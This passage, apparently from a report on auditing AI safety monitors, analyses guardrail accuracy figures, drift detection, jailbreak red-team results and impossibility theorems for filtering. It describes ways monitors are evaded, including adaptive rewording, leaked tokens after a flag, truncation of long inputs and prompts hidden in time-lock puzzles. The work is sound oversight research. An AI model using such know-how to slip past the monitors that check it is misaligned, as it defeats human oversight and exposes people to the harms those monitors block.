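In the examples so far, the monitor's decision at least reaches the log. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed system whose official pass or fail result left out most of what the monitor had detected. The system is an AI agent that takes food and drink orders by chat, and they tested it as set up for a Singapore coffee brand whose customers speak English and Mandarin.

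A program generated test conversations from 34 families of scenarios, such as cancellations, large groups and dietary restrictions. Most conversations had five to nine customer messages. A language model judge scored each conversation, or "round", on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its service. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate then passed or failed the round.

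For comparison, an analyst read the full conversations, along with the agent's calls to tools such as the shopping cart. The analyst recorded a systematic problem only if it recurred across several rounds, scenario families or languages. In one batch, a second reviewer also tried to refute each of the 147 suspected problems, and 85 survived.

In a batch of 100 rounds, the gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a smaller batch, human review found nine systematic problems. The automated system had caught two of them, or 22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%. The "one in five" in the title is closer to a pooled estimate of about 18%, which the paper gives only as an order of magnitude.

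The batches share some round numbers, so the two captured problems presumably reached the judge's own log of low scores but not the gate.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the judge's notes in a set of 220 rounds to find out why the gate flagged nothing. The gate had passed all 220, but the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with confirming the order or with the contents of the cart. The judge had no category for such problems and scored 113 of the 114 under brand tone. It did this, for instance, in a family of scenarios where a customer asks about the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then says to confirm the order anyway.

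Better categories would not have been enough, because the gate didn't read the judge's scores or notes. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed check. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. All 144 rounds in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note still passed.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the number of defects from a record with no flags. Its numerator is then specificity minus 1, which is zero or negative, so for any test better than chance the estimate is zero or below, however many defects there were. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reader can't use a 0% failure rate to put any limit on the true rate without independent data.

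The judge may have been less accurate than the paper suggests. It wrote notes on 57% of rounds, but when two people labelled another 80 rounds without seeing its output, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. The samples may differ, but many of the notes could be false alarms, and the paper does not measure the judge's specificity. If the notes had been connected directly to the gate, many good conversations might have failed.

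The human count is not exact either. The two labellers agreed on 72 of the 80 rounds, and in seven of the eight disagreements one of them had missed a real defect. Only one analyst checked the 100-round batch, so it may well have contained more than the 23 defects found.

The percentages come from one vendor's system, set up for one customer, and the samples are small. The generated conversations also included more long, complicated cases than ordinary traffic does, which probably made the automated checks look worse. Most of the defects concerned service quality, and the simulated customers were not trying to deceive a monitor. Deliberate evasion could lower a misuse monitor's sensitivity further. However, companies that block requests automatically have at least connected some classifier to an action.

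The small samples matter less for the gate. It did not use the judge's scores or notes, so it could pass any number of conversations with mishandled orders without flagging one, unless a fixed check covered the fault. Another month of empty logs would not have revealed this, but an auditor could have discovered it by asking which outputs the gate used.

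## How far do published accuracy figures carry over to deployment?

An auditor needs to know a monitor's sensitivity to estimate how many violations it missed. Usually the only available figure comes from a test that the developer or an outside researcher ran before deployment or separately from it. These figures can drop sharply when the test material changes, though some of the largest reported drops are partly due to how the researchers counted.

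### How an accuracy figure is made

A tester collects prompts or answers and labels each one as a violation or harmless. The classifier scores them, and the tester chooses a threshold above which they are flagged. The tester then compares the flags with the labels to calculate the sensitivity, the specificity or a summary of both.

A published accuracy figure applies to a deployed monitor only if the test items resemble the monitor's traffic. Testers often leave out doubtful items because people can't agree how to label them. For *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, two authors had to approve every item in the set of moderation prompts as clearly harmful or clearly harmless. They expect borderline items would raise the false alarm rate, but they did not measure this. Users send many borderline requests, such as a question about fatal doses that could come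 from a nurse.

The threshold in the test also has to match the one in use. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields, an open classifier called Aegis-Guard-D caught 75.4% of harmful prompts at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, but 43.5% at one that allowed 1%. Companies often tune for far fewer false alarms than that, as Cunningham and colleagues did, so we can infer very little about their monitors from a sensitivity measured at 5% false alarms.

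### Young's test with new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) is the best-known study of the gap between published and deployed accuracy. Young tested ten publicly available guardrail models, which are classifiers built to check prompts or answers, on 1,445 English prompts in 21 categories. About 1,300 prompts came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and many of them placed a harmful request in a professional setting. In one, a person claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to the client's vendor database.

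Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy overall. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 45.6 percentage points for eight other models.

However, accuracy counts harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and the public set had a larger share of harmless prompts (roughly 500 of 1,300, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones). A model that lets almost everything through will therefore have a much higher accuracy on the public set, even if it catches the same share of violations in both. Young also gives each model's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, from which its sensitivity on each set can be estimated. The ranges in the last two columns allow for any result on the ten new harmless prompts.

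| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Sensitivity, public | Sensitivity, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did classify prompts less well on the new set. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its accuracy fell 26 points almost entirely because the new set has few harmless prompts.

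Young considers Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B the best at generalising and suggests it may suit companies that expect new attacks. The model caught more of the new prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it correctly classified only 65.7% of harmless prompts. It also answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses, and some of those answers contained the harmful material it should have blocked.

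The new prompts don't give a good estimate of sensitivity in deployment either. There are only 145 of them, and Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed. Ordinary traffic will contain many plainer violations.

Young's ranking by accuracy could also reverse on real traffic, where violations are rare. The community-made model LlamaGuard-7B came last with 38.0% accuracy, passing 99.4% of harmless prompts but catching only 4.5% of harmful ones. If one conversation in 10,000 broke the rule, its accuracy would be about 99.4%, ahead of Qwen3Guard's 91.2%.

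### The settings of the test

The same model can look strict in one study and lenient in another. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that Google's ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision, so they caught most unsafe content but often flagged safe content too. In Young's test, two ShieldGemma models caught only 32% and 45% of harmful prompts and passed about 95% of harmless ones. The two studies used different test items, but the instructions around each item may also have affected the results. When Young tried seven instruction templates on the smaller ShieldGemma model, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

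A cost-saving limit on reply length can disable a monitor. Some monitors use a reasoning model, which writes hidden reasoning before it gives a verdict. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) limited three such models to 16 tokens per reply, and none of them returned a valid score in 100 attempts because they ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. If the surrounding software replaces an empty reply with a default score of "safe", the log will show 100 unflagged items. An auditor should therefore ask whether the tested version had the same instructions and limits as the deployed one.

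### Why scores fall on unfamiliar data

Young's main explanation is contamination, meaning that the developers' training data included the public test prompts. This is plausible because anyone can download those prompts, but Young acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the vendor Zenity, trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 items in all. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious item a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test items came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on the other 17.

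The difference arose because the probes had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could classify their items correctly by recognising, say, the format of an office email. A separate classifier could identify an item's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Memorised prompts are unlikely to explain the difference, because the test items were separate from the training items in both cases. Reweighting the data and several other standard remedies did not close the gap.

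How to retest the classifier depends on which explanation is right. If contamination is the problem, a tester can fix it by writing new prompts in the style of the old ones. If the classifier relies on style, those prompts will produce the same inflated score, so the tester needs material from a different source.

Accuracy may also fall because a test covers something the classifier was not designed to detect. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on an unseen set. *GuardNet* attributes this to a failure to generalise to newer attacks. But Fomin classes ProtectAI's second-version detector as one for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes). The unseen set came from JailbreakBench, where many of the harmful items are direct requests, such as one for a script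 that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, and a prompt-injection detector might reasonably not flag those.

Some of Young's labels are open to a similar objection. One of the new prompts shown in the paper asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many companies would want their assistant to answer it. A deployer might disagree with the annotators' labels, even though the annotators agreed closely with each other.

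Others cannot easily repeat Young's study, because Young withheld the detailed prompt templates to prevent misuse. The nearest newer check is *CorrectGuard*, by Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft. They ran Qwen3Guard-8B on 13 public datasets, weighted equally. The model was 68% accurate, missing 46% of violations and flagging 7% of harmless items. All of this material was public, so a model can do badly even without new prompts. Several of the datasets contain prompt injections, which may partly explain the low score. The 91.0% in Young's study therefore depended on the choice of public datasets.

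### Different rules, languages and lengths

A classifier that is accurate under the rules it learned may still be a poor monitor for a company with different rules. Nandwana and colleagues tested several guardrail models on Roblox's rules, which cover matters such as directing children to other platforms and asking for donations. Policy experts labelled the 2,872 test items. WildGuard-7B had an F1 of 88.9% on the prompts from its developers' benchmark but 15.1% on the Roblox set. On the Roblox set, LlamaGuard3-8B scored 3.5% and ShieldGemma, the best of the outside guardrail models, scored 55.5%.

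Roblox's model scored 79.6% on the company's own test. When the team retrained it without the synthetic examples it had generated, largely from Roblox's policy, the score fell to 20.3%. Most of the model's advantage seems to come from having learned that policy, so a company with unusual rules probably can't rely on a general-purpose classifier's published score.

A classifier can miss more violations when a policy includes even one rule it wasn't trained on. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) added a rule that an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers trained only to detect harmful content caught violations of this rule about 12 percentage points less often than violations of the rules they were trained on.

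Published figures also tend to come from tests on single exchanges in English, as in Young's study and Sandoval and Topcu's. Young cites earlier research in which guardrails did consistently worse in other languages, so an English figure is probably too high for a service whose users write in many languages.

Some systems truncate long conversations before the classifier receives them. This happened in Leong's experiment, which included harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 items, the classifier received only harmless text. A deployed monitor with the same limit would miss any violation past the cutoff, however accurate its classifier was. Some classifiers do worse on long text even when they receive all of it, as Kramár and colleagues found with probes trained on short prompts.

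### When a language model supplies the labels

Human labelling is expensive, so testers often use a language model as the judge of which items are violations. The reported accuracy measures agreement with that judge. Suppose a test set contains 100 real violations, and the judge wrongly labels 20 of them harmless. If the classifier misses the same 20 and catches the other 80, its reported sensitivity is 100%, but its true sensitivity is 80%. Such shared errors are most likely when the classifier learned from the judge's labels, or when both come from similar models.

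*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark to four open models, using five attack methods. A fifth judge scored all the answers, and people labelled only the ones it scored as harmful. They produced 6,642 labels on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Labels of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

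The four judges did only slightly better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. One judge was right about 45% of the time on one model's answers to unaltered requests, and about 58% on another's. A different threshold would not have helped much. For one judge on one model's answers, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

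Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges made the same mistakes. On some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When a company reports agreement between three models as validation, the models may therefore agree because they share an error.

The study exaggerates how badly these judges would do on ordinary material, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify and are how most attacks end. People labelled none of the answers that the first judge passed, so the study also provides little evidence about how often harmful answers are missed. But an auditor measuring a monitor's precision faces much the same task, since a first classifier has flagged every item in the sample. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. (The paper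 swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) If the company has another language model review the flagged items, a person should check a good number of its verdicts.

Sandoval and Topcu labeled their data with GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, then scored their results again with human labels from the original datasets. The model agreed with the human labels on about 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in the other. This is much better than chance, but a model that mislabels 7% of items can't verify a monitor whose false alarm rate is supposed to be 0.1%.

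### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the items with a score of 0.9 are violations. Calibration matters when a company uses scores to decide which accounts to review, or when an auditor reads logged scores as probabilities.

Calibration, like precision, doesn't carry over when prevalence changes a lot. Suppose half the test items are violations, and a score of 0.9 correctly means a 90% chance of a violation. On traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is a violation, the same score means a chance of only about 0.09%.

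The scores themselves can also become less reliable. A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, summarised in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that guardrail models tended to be overconfident, and that this got worse with jailbreaks and with answers from different models. Faulkner and colleagues found that some scores could still rank decisions from more to less reliable after the data changed, even though the probabilities had become less accurate. A company whose scores still rank decisions well can use them to decide what to review first, but if the probabilities have become less accurate, it shouldn't add them up to estimate the number of violations.

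### Detecting drift without labels

Even an accuracy figure that was right at launch can become wrong as users, topics and wording change. A company rarely has the fresh labels needed to detect this, so drift detectors track changes in the classifier's scores instead.

A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. The detector stores a reference set of scores from ordinary traffic and compares it with the most recent scores, perhaps the last 100. For every possible score s, it calculates the share of items at or below s in each group, written F_ref(s) and F_recent(s). The test statistic is the largest difference between them:

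D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_ref(s)|

If D exceeds a limit that the company set using ordinary traffic, the detector raises an alarm.

Leong tested a detector for changes in incoming prompts on four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, using five kinds of change and 800 runs in total. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 altered ones, most of them harmful. The detector succeeded in 86.8% of runs, meaning it raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream without a switch. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 items after the switch on average. Every run produced an alarm, so the failures were all alarms raised before the switch or on the unchanged stream.

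This task is much easier than the one a real company faces, because the traffic changed from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point. In a separate simulation, the KS detector caught at least 80% of cases only once about 20% of the traffic had changed. A method that adds up small deviations over time could detect a change in 4% of traffic, but only after about 930 items. If violations rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1% of traffic, the KS statistic D would change by less than 0.001, and neither method would be likely to detect the increase.

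The detector also reacts to harmless changes. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless traffic for one classifier with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An alarm means only that the scores have changed, so somebody still has to label a sample to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

Sandoval and Topcu tried to estimate accuracy more directly by training small probes on a classifier's internal activations to predict whether each verdict was wrong under the deployer's policy. They used separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict is a missed violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the violations the classifiers had missed.

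They then used the probes to detect drift in traffic that Llama Guard 3 was checking. In each run they added items from one harm category that the probes had not learned, gradually raising its share from zero to 30%. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. On their schedule, roughly 400 items from that category would have arrived by then. The system also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no drift. A KS test on the ordinary scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later but with no false alarms, so the probes offered little advantage for detection alone.

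The probes were more useful for repair. After an alarm, the researchers labelled a few hundred new items and updated the probes, which restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases. But some later changes raised no alarm because the reference traffic already contained so much harmful material. The system asked for new labels only after an alarm, so in those cases nobody could tell whether the monitor had become less accurate. The researchers simulated the drift. The method also needs the classifier's activations, which a company that rents its monitor through an API won't normally have.

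Some companies can't label live traffic because they have promised customers that no person will read it. Faulkner and colleagues tested whether another model could estimate how often the monitor was right. They gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples and asked it whether each of a guardrail model's decisions was correct, using datasets from which it had no examples. For the weakest guardrail, it judged 84% of decisions correctly, compared with 58% for assuming that the guardrail was always right. For Qwen3Guard, the best version reached 79%, compared with 68% for the same assumption, but it beat that assumption on only 6 of the 13 datasets. GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better classifier than the guardrails. It also had to receive the prompts, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced them with coded fingerprints to protect privacy.

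### What developers disclose about deployed monitors

System cards and technical papers from developers describe the monitors those developers use, which studies of open models can't do. OpenAI's sensitivity figures for GPT-5.6's monitor, such as 80.6% in cybersecurity, come from cases chosen to be hard. Live violations may be easier to detect, or users may have found evasions that the cases don't include, so sensitivity in deployment could be higher or lower. The precision of the estimate also depends on how many violations were tested. With 200, the margin of error around 80.6% would be about 5.5 percentage points either way, and with 50 it would be about 11.

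Anthropic's researchers reported a 0.05% flag rate from real users, but that rate doesn't measure sensitivity. An auditor can't combine it with OpenAI's figures to describe a typical monitor, because the two companies have different users, rules and thresholds.

The auditor with the June log does not know what share of real violations the monitor caught in ordinary traffic. To use a test result instead, the auditor would need the monitor's sensitivity and false alarm rate, both measured at the deployed threshold, with separate results for the main languages and for long conversations. The company would also have to disclose who labelled the test items, how many items there were, and which version of the classifier it tested. For example, a figure for Fable 5's biology classifier from before August 2026 describes a version that Anthropic has since retuned.

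## What happens when users try to evade the monitor?

Most published accuracy figures are for users who don't try to disguise a forbidden request. But someone who wants malicious software has good reason to reword the request until the monitor misses it. Expert testers still get past the best-defended systems, though it now takes them hours instead of minutes. Tests against determined attackers therefore can't show that nobody evaded the monitor, but they can support narrower claims.

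### Why learned classifiers can be evaded

A classifier has to extrapolate when it scores a prompt unlike its training examples, and no training set comes close to covering what users could type. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to label, so a classifier will almost certainly score some violations as harmless.

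Ordinary users run into these exceptions by chance, while evaders search for them. Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 99.9%, so its miss rate m is 0.001. A user who tries k different wordings gets at least one past the monitor with probability:

1 − (1 − m)^k

If a monitor catches 99.9% of violating requests, the chance that at least one gets through is 0.1% for one attempt and about 63% for 1,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. Evaders learn from each failure, which improves their chances, but the monitor may also catch some requests in every wording they can think of. Once a wording works, the user can repeat it, and the monitor's sensitivity for that user drops from 99.9% to nearly zero.

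Users who try to evade a monitor depend on feedback. Zhang and colleagues, who built the SelfGrader detector, model an evader who has a fixed goal and a limited number of rounds, and who can refine each request using the replies to earlier ones. Some evaders see only those replies, while others can inspect the model's internal calculations. An evader can learn from a refusal that it's time to try something else, and can learn the same from the notice that Fable 5's users get when the system sends their request to a weaker model. A company could hide these decisions, but then users with harmless requests wouldn't know why their answers had become worse.

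If a developer lowered the threshold until no attack got through, the monitor would also block many ambiguous but harmless requests. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the defender tries to minimise the probability that an attack succeeds plus the probability that the monitor blocks a harmless request. A monitor that blocked everything would stop every attack but do badly on this measure, because it would also block every harmless request.

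Developers often build the monitor from the same kind of model it protects. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, are smaller Claude models with further training. Models trained on similar text are likely to misread similar things, so wording that gets past the main model's refusal training may also get past the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of shared errors between monitors. Two classifiers of different sizes ranked attempted jailbreaks more similarly than a classifier and an activation probe did, and combining the two classifiers improved robustness only modestly.

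If a monitor differs from the main model by being much smaller, as it usually is to save money, it may be unable to interpret a request that the main model can. A company can reduce this gap with a larger monitor, but it pays for the extra computation on every request.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, the tester sends a prepared list of attacks and reports the percentage that the monitor blocks. In an adaptive test, the tester changes the attacks in response to what the monitor catches, then reports how many succeeded and how much time or how many attempts they took.

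Suppose a monitor blocks 950 of 1,000 attacks on a fixed list. The 95% block rate would apply to a user who picked attacks from the list at random and never learned which ones worked. A real evader would need about 20 random picks, on average, to find one of the 50 that got through, and could then keep using it. If the monitor blocked 99%, the evader would need about 100 picks. Both estimates assume that the evader only uses attacks on the list.

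Fixed lists of prompts contain only known attacks, and developers may have trained on them. New prompts only partly solve this, because Young did not revise the 145 new prompts after each verdict. Even the poor results on them therefore don't show what a persistent user could achieve.

In *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), seven leading language models used as moderators missed 38.4% of Chinese texts that had already escaped moderation. After twelve rounds of adaptive rewording, they missed 80.3%.

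Cunningham and colleagues used both kinds of test. On a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, their best activation probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful ones. None of the training data came from these attackers, which makes the test fairer than many. But when the researchers combined the probe with another classifier, they chose the weights that worked best on this same collection, so the results for the combination are probably slightly inflated. They used live attackers to judge the finished system.

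A fixed test is still useful for comparing versions. If an engineer loosens the monitor, running the same list of attacks before and after will show whether it now misses any it used to catch. An adaptive test is harder to repeat because its result depends on the testers' skill, time and knowledge of the system. If they find no way to evade the monitor in 100 hours, the company learns that those particular testers would need longer than that.

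### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented defence against determined attackers is a series of classifiers that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system, named after its "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate training examples, which the developers translate, paraphrase and disguise in known ways to add variety.

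The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that obtained answers to ten forbidden questions. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and the central estimate from usage logs is 4,720 hours. None of them got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six answers.

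A fault in the software around the output classifier caused one report of an apparent universal jailbreak. The fault let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed it, and the log would have contained a correct flag for each answer.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues trained another version with fewer false alarms. It raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test, the system with this version refused more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, while the 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on the later version, so presenting them together as the performance of one monitor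 would be misleading.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four later designs against human attackers, using eight forbidden questions. The designs progress from separate prompt and answer classifiers to the final cascade of a probe and a classifier. They counted a breach as high-risk if one strategy got answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

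| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk breaches | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

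The final design's clearest improvement is its lower computing cost. If the older design added about 24% to the cost of running the main model, as the 2025 version did, the final one would add a little under 1%. A company would then have much less reason to monitor only part of its traffic.

The improvement in false alarms is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the cascade without a probe both had lower rates than the final system.

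The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk breach, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that got all eight answers with at least half the detail. If the final design were as weak as the older one, we would expect about 3.7 breaches in 198,000 attempts, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The researchers also changed the bounty rules and the questions partway through the series, so some of the difference between the designs may come from those changes.

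The attackers' skill may matter even more. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An auditor who read only the bounty results would have missed this weakness. When a company reports that testers found nothing, the auditor should ask who the testers were and whether they could automate their attempts.

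These results also cover only one area. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed instructions on making nerve agents, so a developer can block questions close to that subject without upsetting many customers. Malicious software is harder to separate from ordinary security work, so the company with the June log can't assume its monitor is as hard to evade as Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

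### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its own experts need to find a bypass. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), who leads the Institute's red team, gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

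A UK government announcement reports a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations in the time experts need to jailbreak a model. This makes the change sound more general than it was, because the comparison covered only two models and one kind of request, biological misuse. The UK AI Security Institute says that expert time is rising only for certain models and kinds of request, and that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

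Davies reports that jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Among the latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the developer. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, as capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A company therefore can't assume that its monitoring will improve just because it buys a newer model.

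Cybersecurity is closer to the June example. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is less than a day's work for a determined criminal, though the average criminal is probably less skilled than the Institute's experts. The Institute's times can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 30 hours because the testers, targets and definitions of success were different.

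The hours an expert needs to evade a monitor may become a worse measure of how hard it is to evade as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does most of the searching, the attacker mainly needs computing time and access to the target. A company that reports how many hours its testers needed should also report how many requests they sent and what tools they used.

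### Vassilev's theorem

So far, the evidence that every monitor can be evaded comes from experience. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, May 2026) that it is mathematically impossible to build a monitor that can't be evaded.

He starts with a policy Π, which divides all possible prompts into those the system accepts and a set Γ that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. He calls the policy's technical controls, including classifiers, "checkers". A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 if and only if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. For instance, T might be the statement that a particular prompt is unacceptable. His main theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement T for which:

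C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

No proof will get the checker to confirm that statement. This is a form of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can't prove every true statement about arithmetic. Vassilev borrows his proof from a version that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

The proof first shows that Γ is infinite, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. Vassilev then picks a number n and considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt in Γ. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Because Γ is infinite, the statement is true for infinitely many prompts in Γ.

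Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that goes through all prompts and proofs in order, stops at the first one the checker confirms, and prints that prompt. The program would have to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits if n is a million. The rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n. It would then print a prompt that supposedly no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for any prompt.

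Vassilev's proof does not support its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, which is unrelated to whether the prompt is harmful. The prompts in question also belong to Γ, which Vassilev defined as the set of prompts that the policy blocks.

The theorem would apply even to a monitor that blocks every prompt, because its checker couldn't prove those statements about program length either. Such a monitor would be useless, but nobody could evade it. To show that every useful monitor has a bypass, the paper would need to connect unprovable statements to harmful prompts the monitor accepts, and it doesn't.

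A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Another weakness appears here, because if short programs can print every forbidden prompt, the statement about program length is false for all of them. Vassilev treats the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker can't prove the statement, but the theorem was supposed to provide a true statement. A maximum length also makes the number of prompts finite, so a large enough table could in principle list the right decision for each one. Vassilev notes that testing every prompt is impossible, and nobody could build the table either, but this is a limit on resources that can be established without Gödel's theorem.

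Vassilev's conclusion is still very plausible, given that the UK AI Security Institute has found a bypass in every system it tested. But even if fully correct, it establishes only that any fixed, finite set of guardrails has at least one bypass. That would be true of a monitor that missed one prompt in 10^50 and of one that missed half of all violations. The theorem doesn't establish how often a monitor misses violations or how hard it is to find a miss, and Vassilev points out that it doesn't give attackers a method either.

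An auditor therefore shouldn't use the theorem to reject a particular company's monitor, since it would apply equally to the best monitor anyone could build. The theorem is more relevant when a company claims its monitor is impossible to evade. In its June 2026 announcement of the proof, NIST presents it as a reason to stop treating security as something a developer finishes before release.

### The hardness of filtering

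Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, a less powerful filter that uses little computing power can't reliably recognise harmful prompts.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for hiding a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the solver squares a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N each time:

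r^(2^t) mod N

As far as anyone knows, a solver can't skip steps or split the work between machines without knowing the two prime factors of N. The puzzle's maker knows them and can get the answer quickly. Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, an evader can hide a harmful request in prompts that look ordinary. A specially built model has time to uncover the request, but a much faster filter can't tell these prompts from innocent ones.

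This result assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in. It also assumes that the filter's developers can send prompts to the model and observe its answers, but that the deployed filter lacks full access to the model's internal workings. Most importantly, the theorem proves that some model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They don't show that Claude or ChatGPT would solve such a puzzle and follow the instructions inside.

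They reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a type of flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason to take the result seriously as a warning, but an auditor can't infer from it how often anyone evades a filter today.

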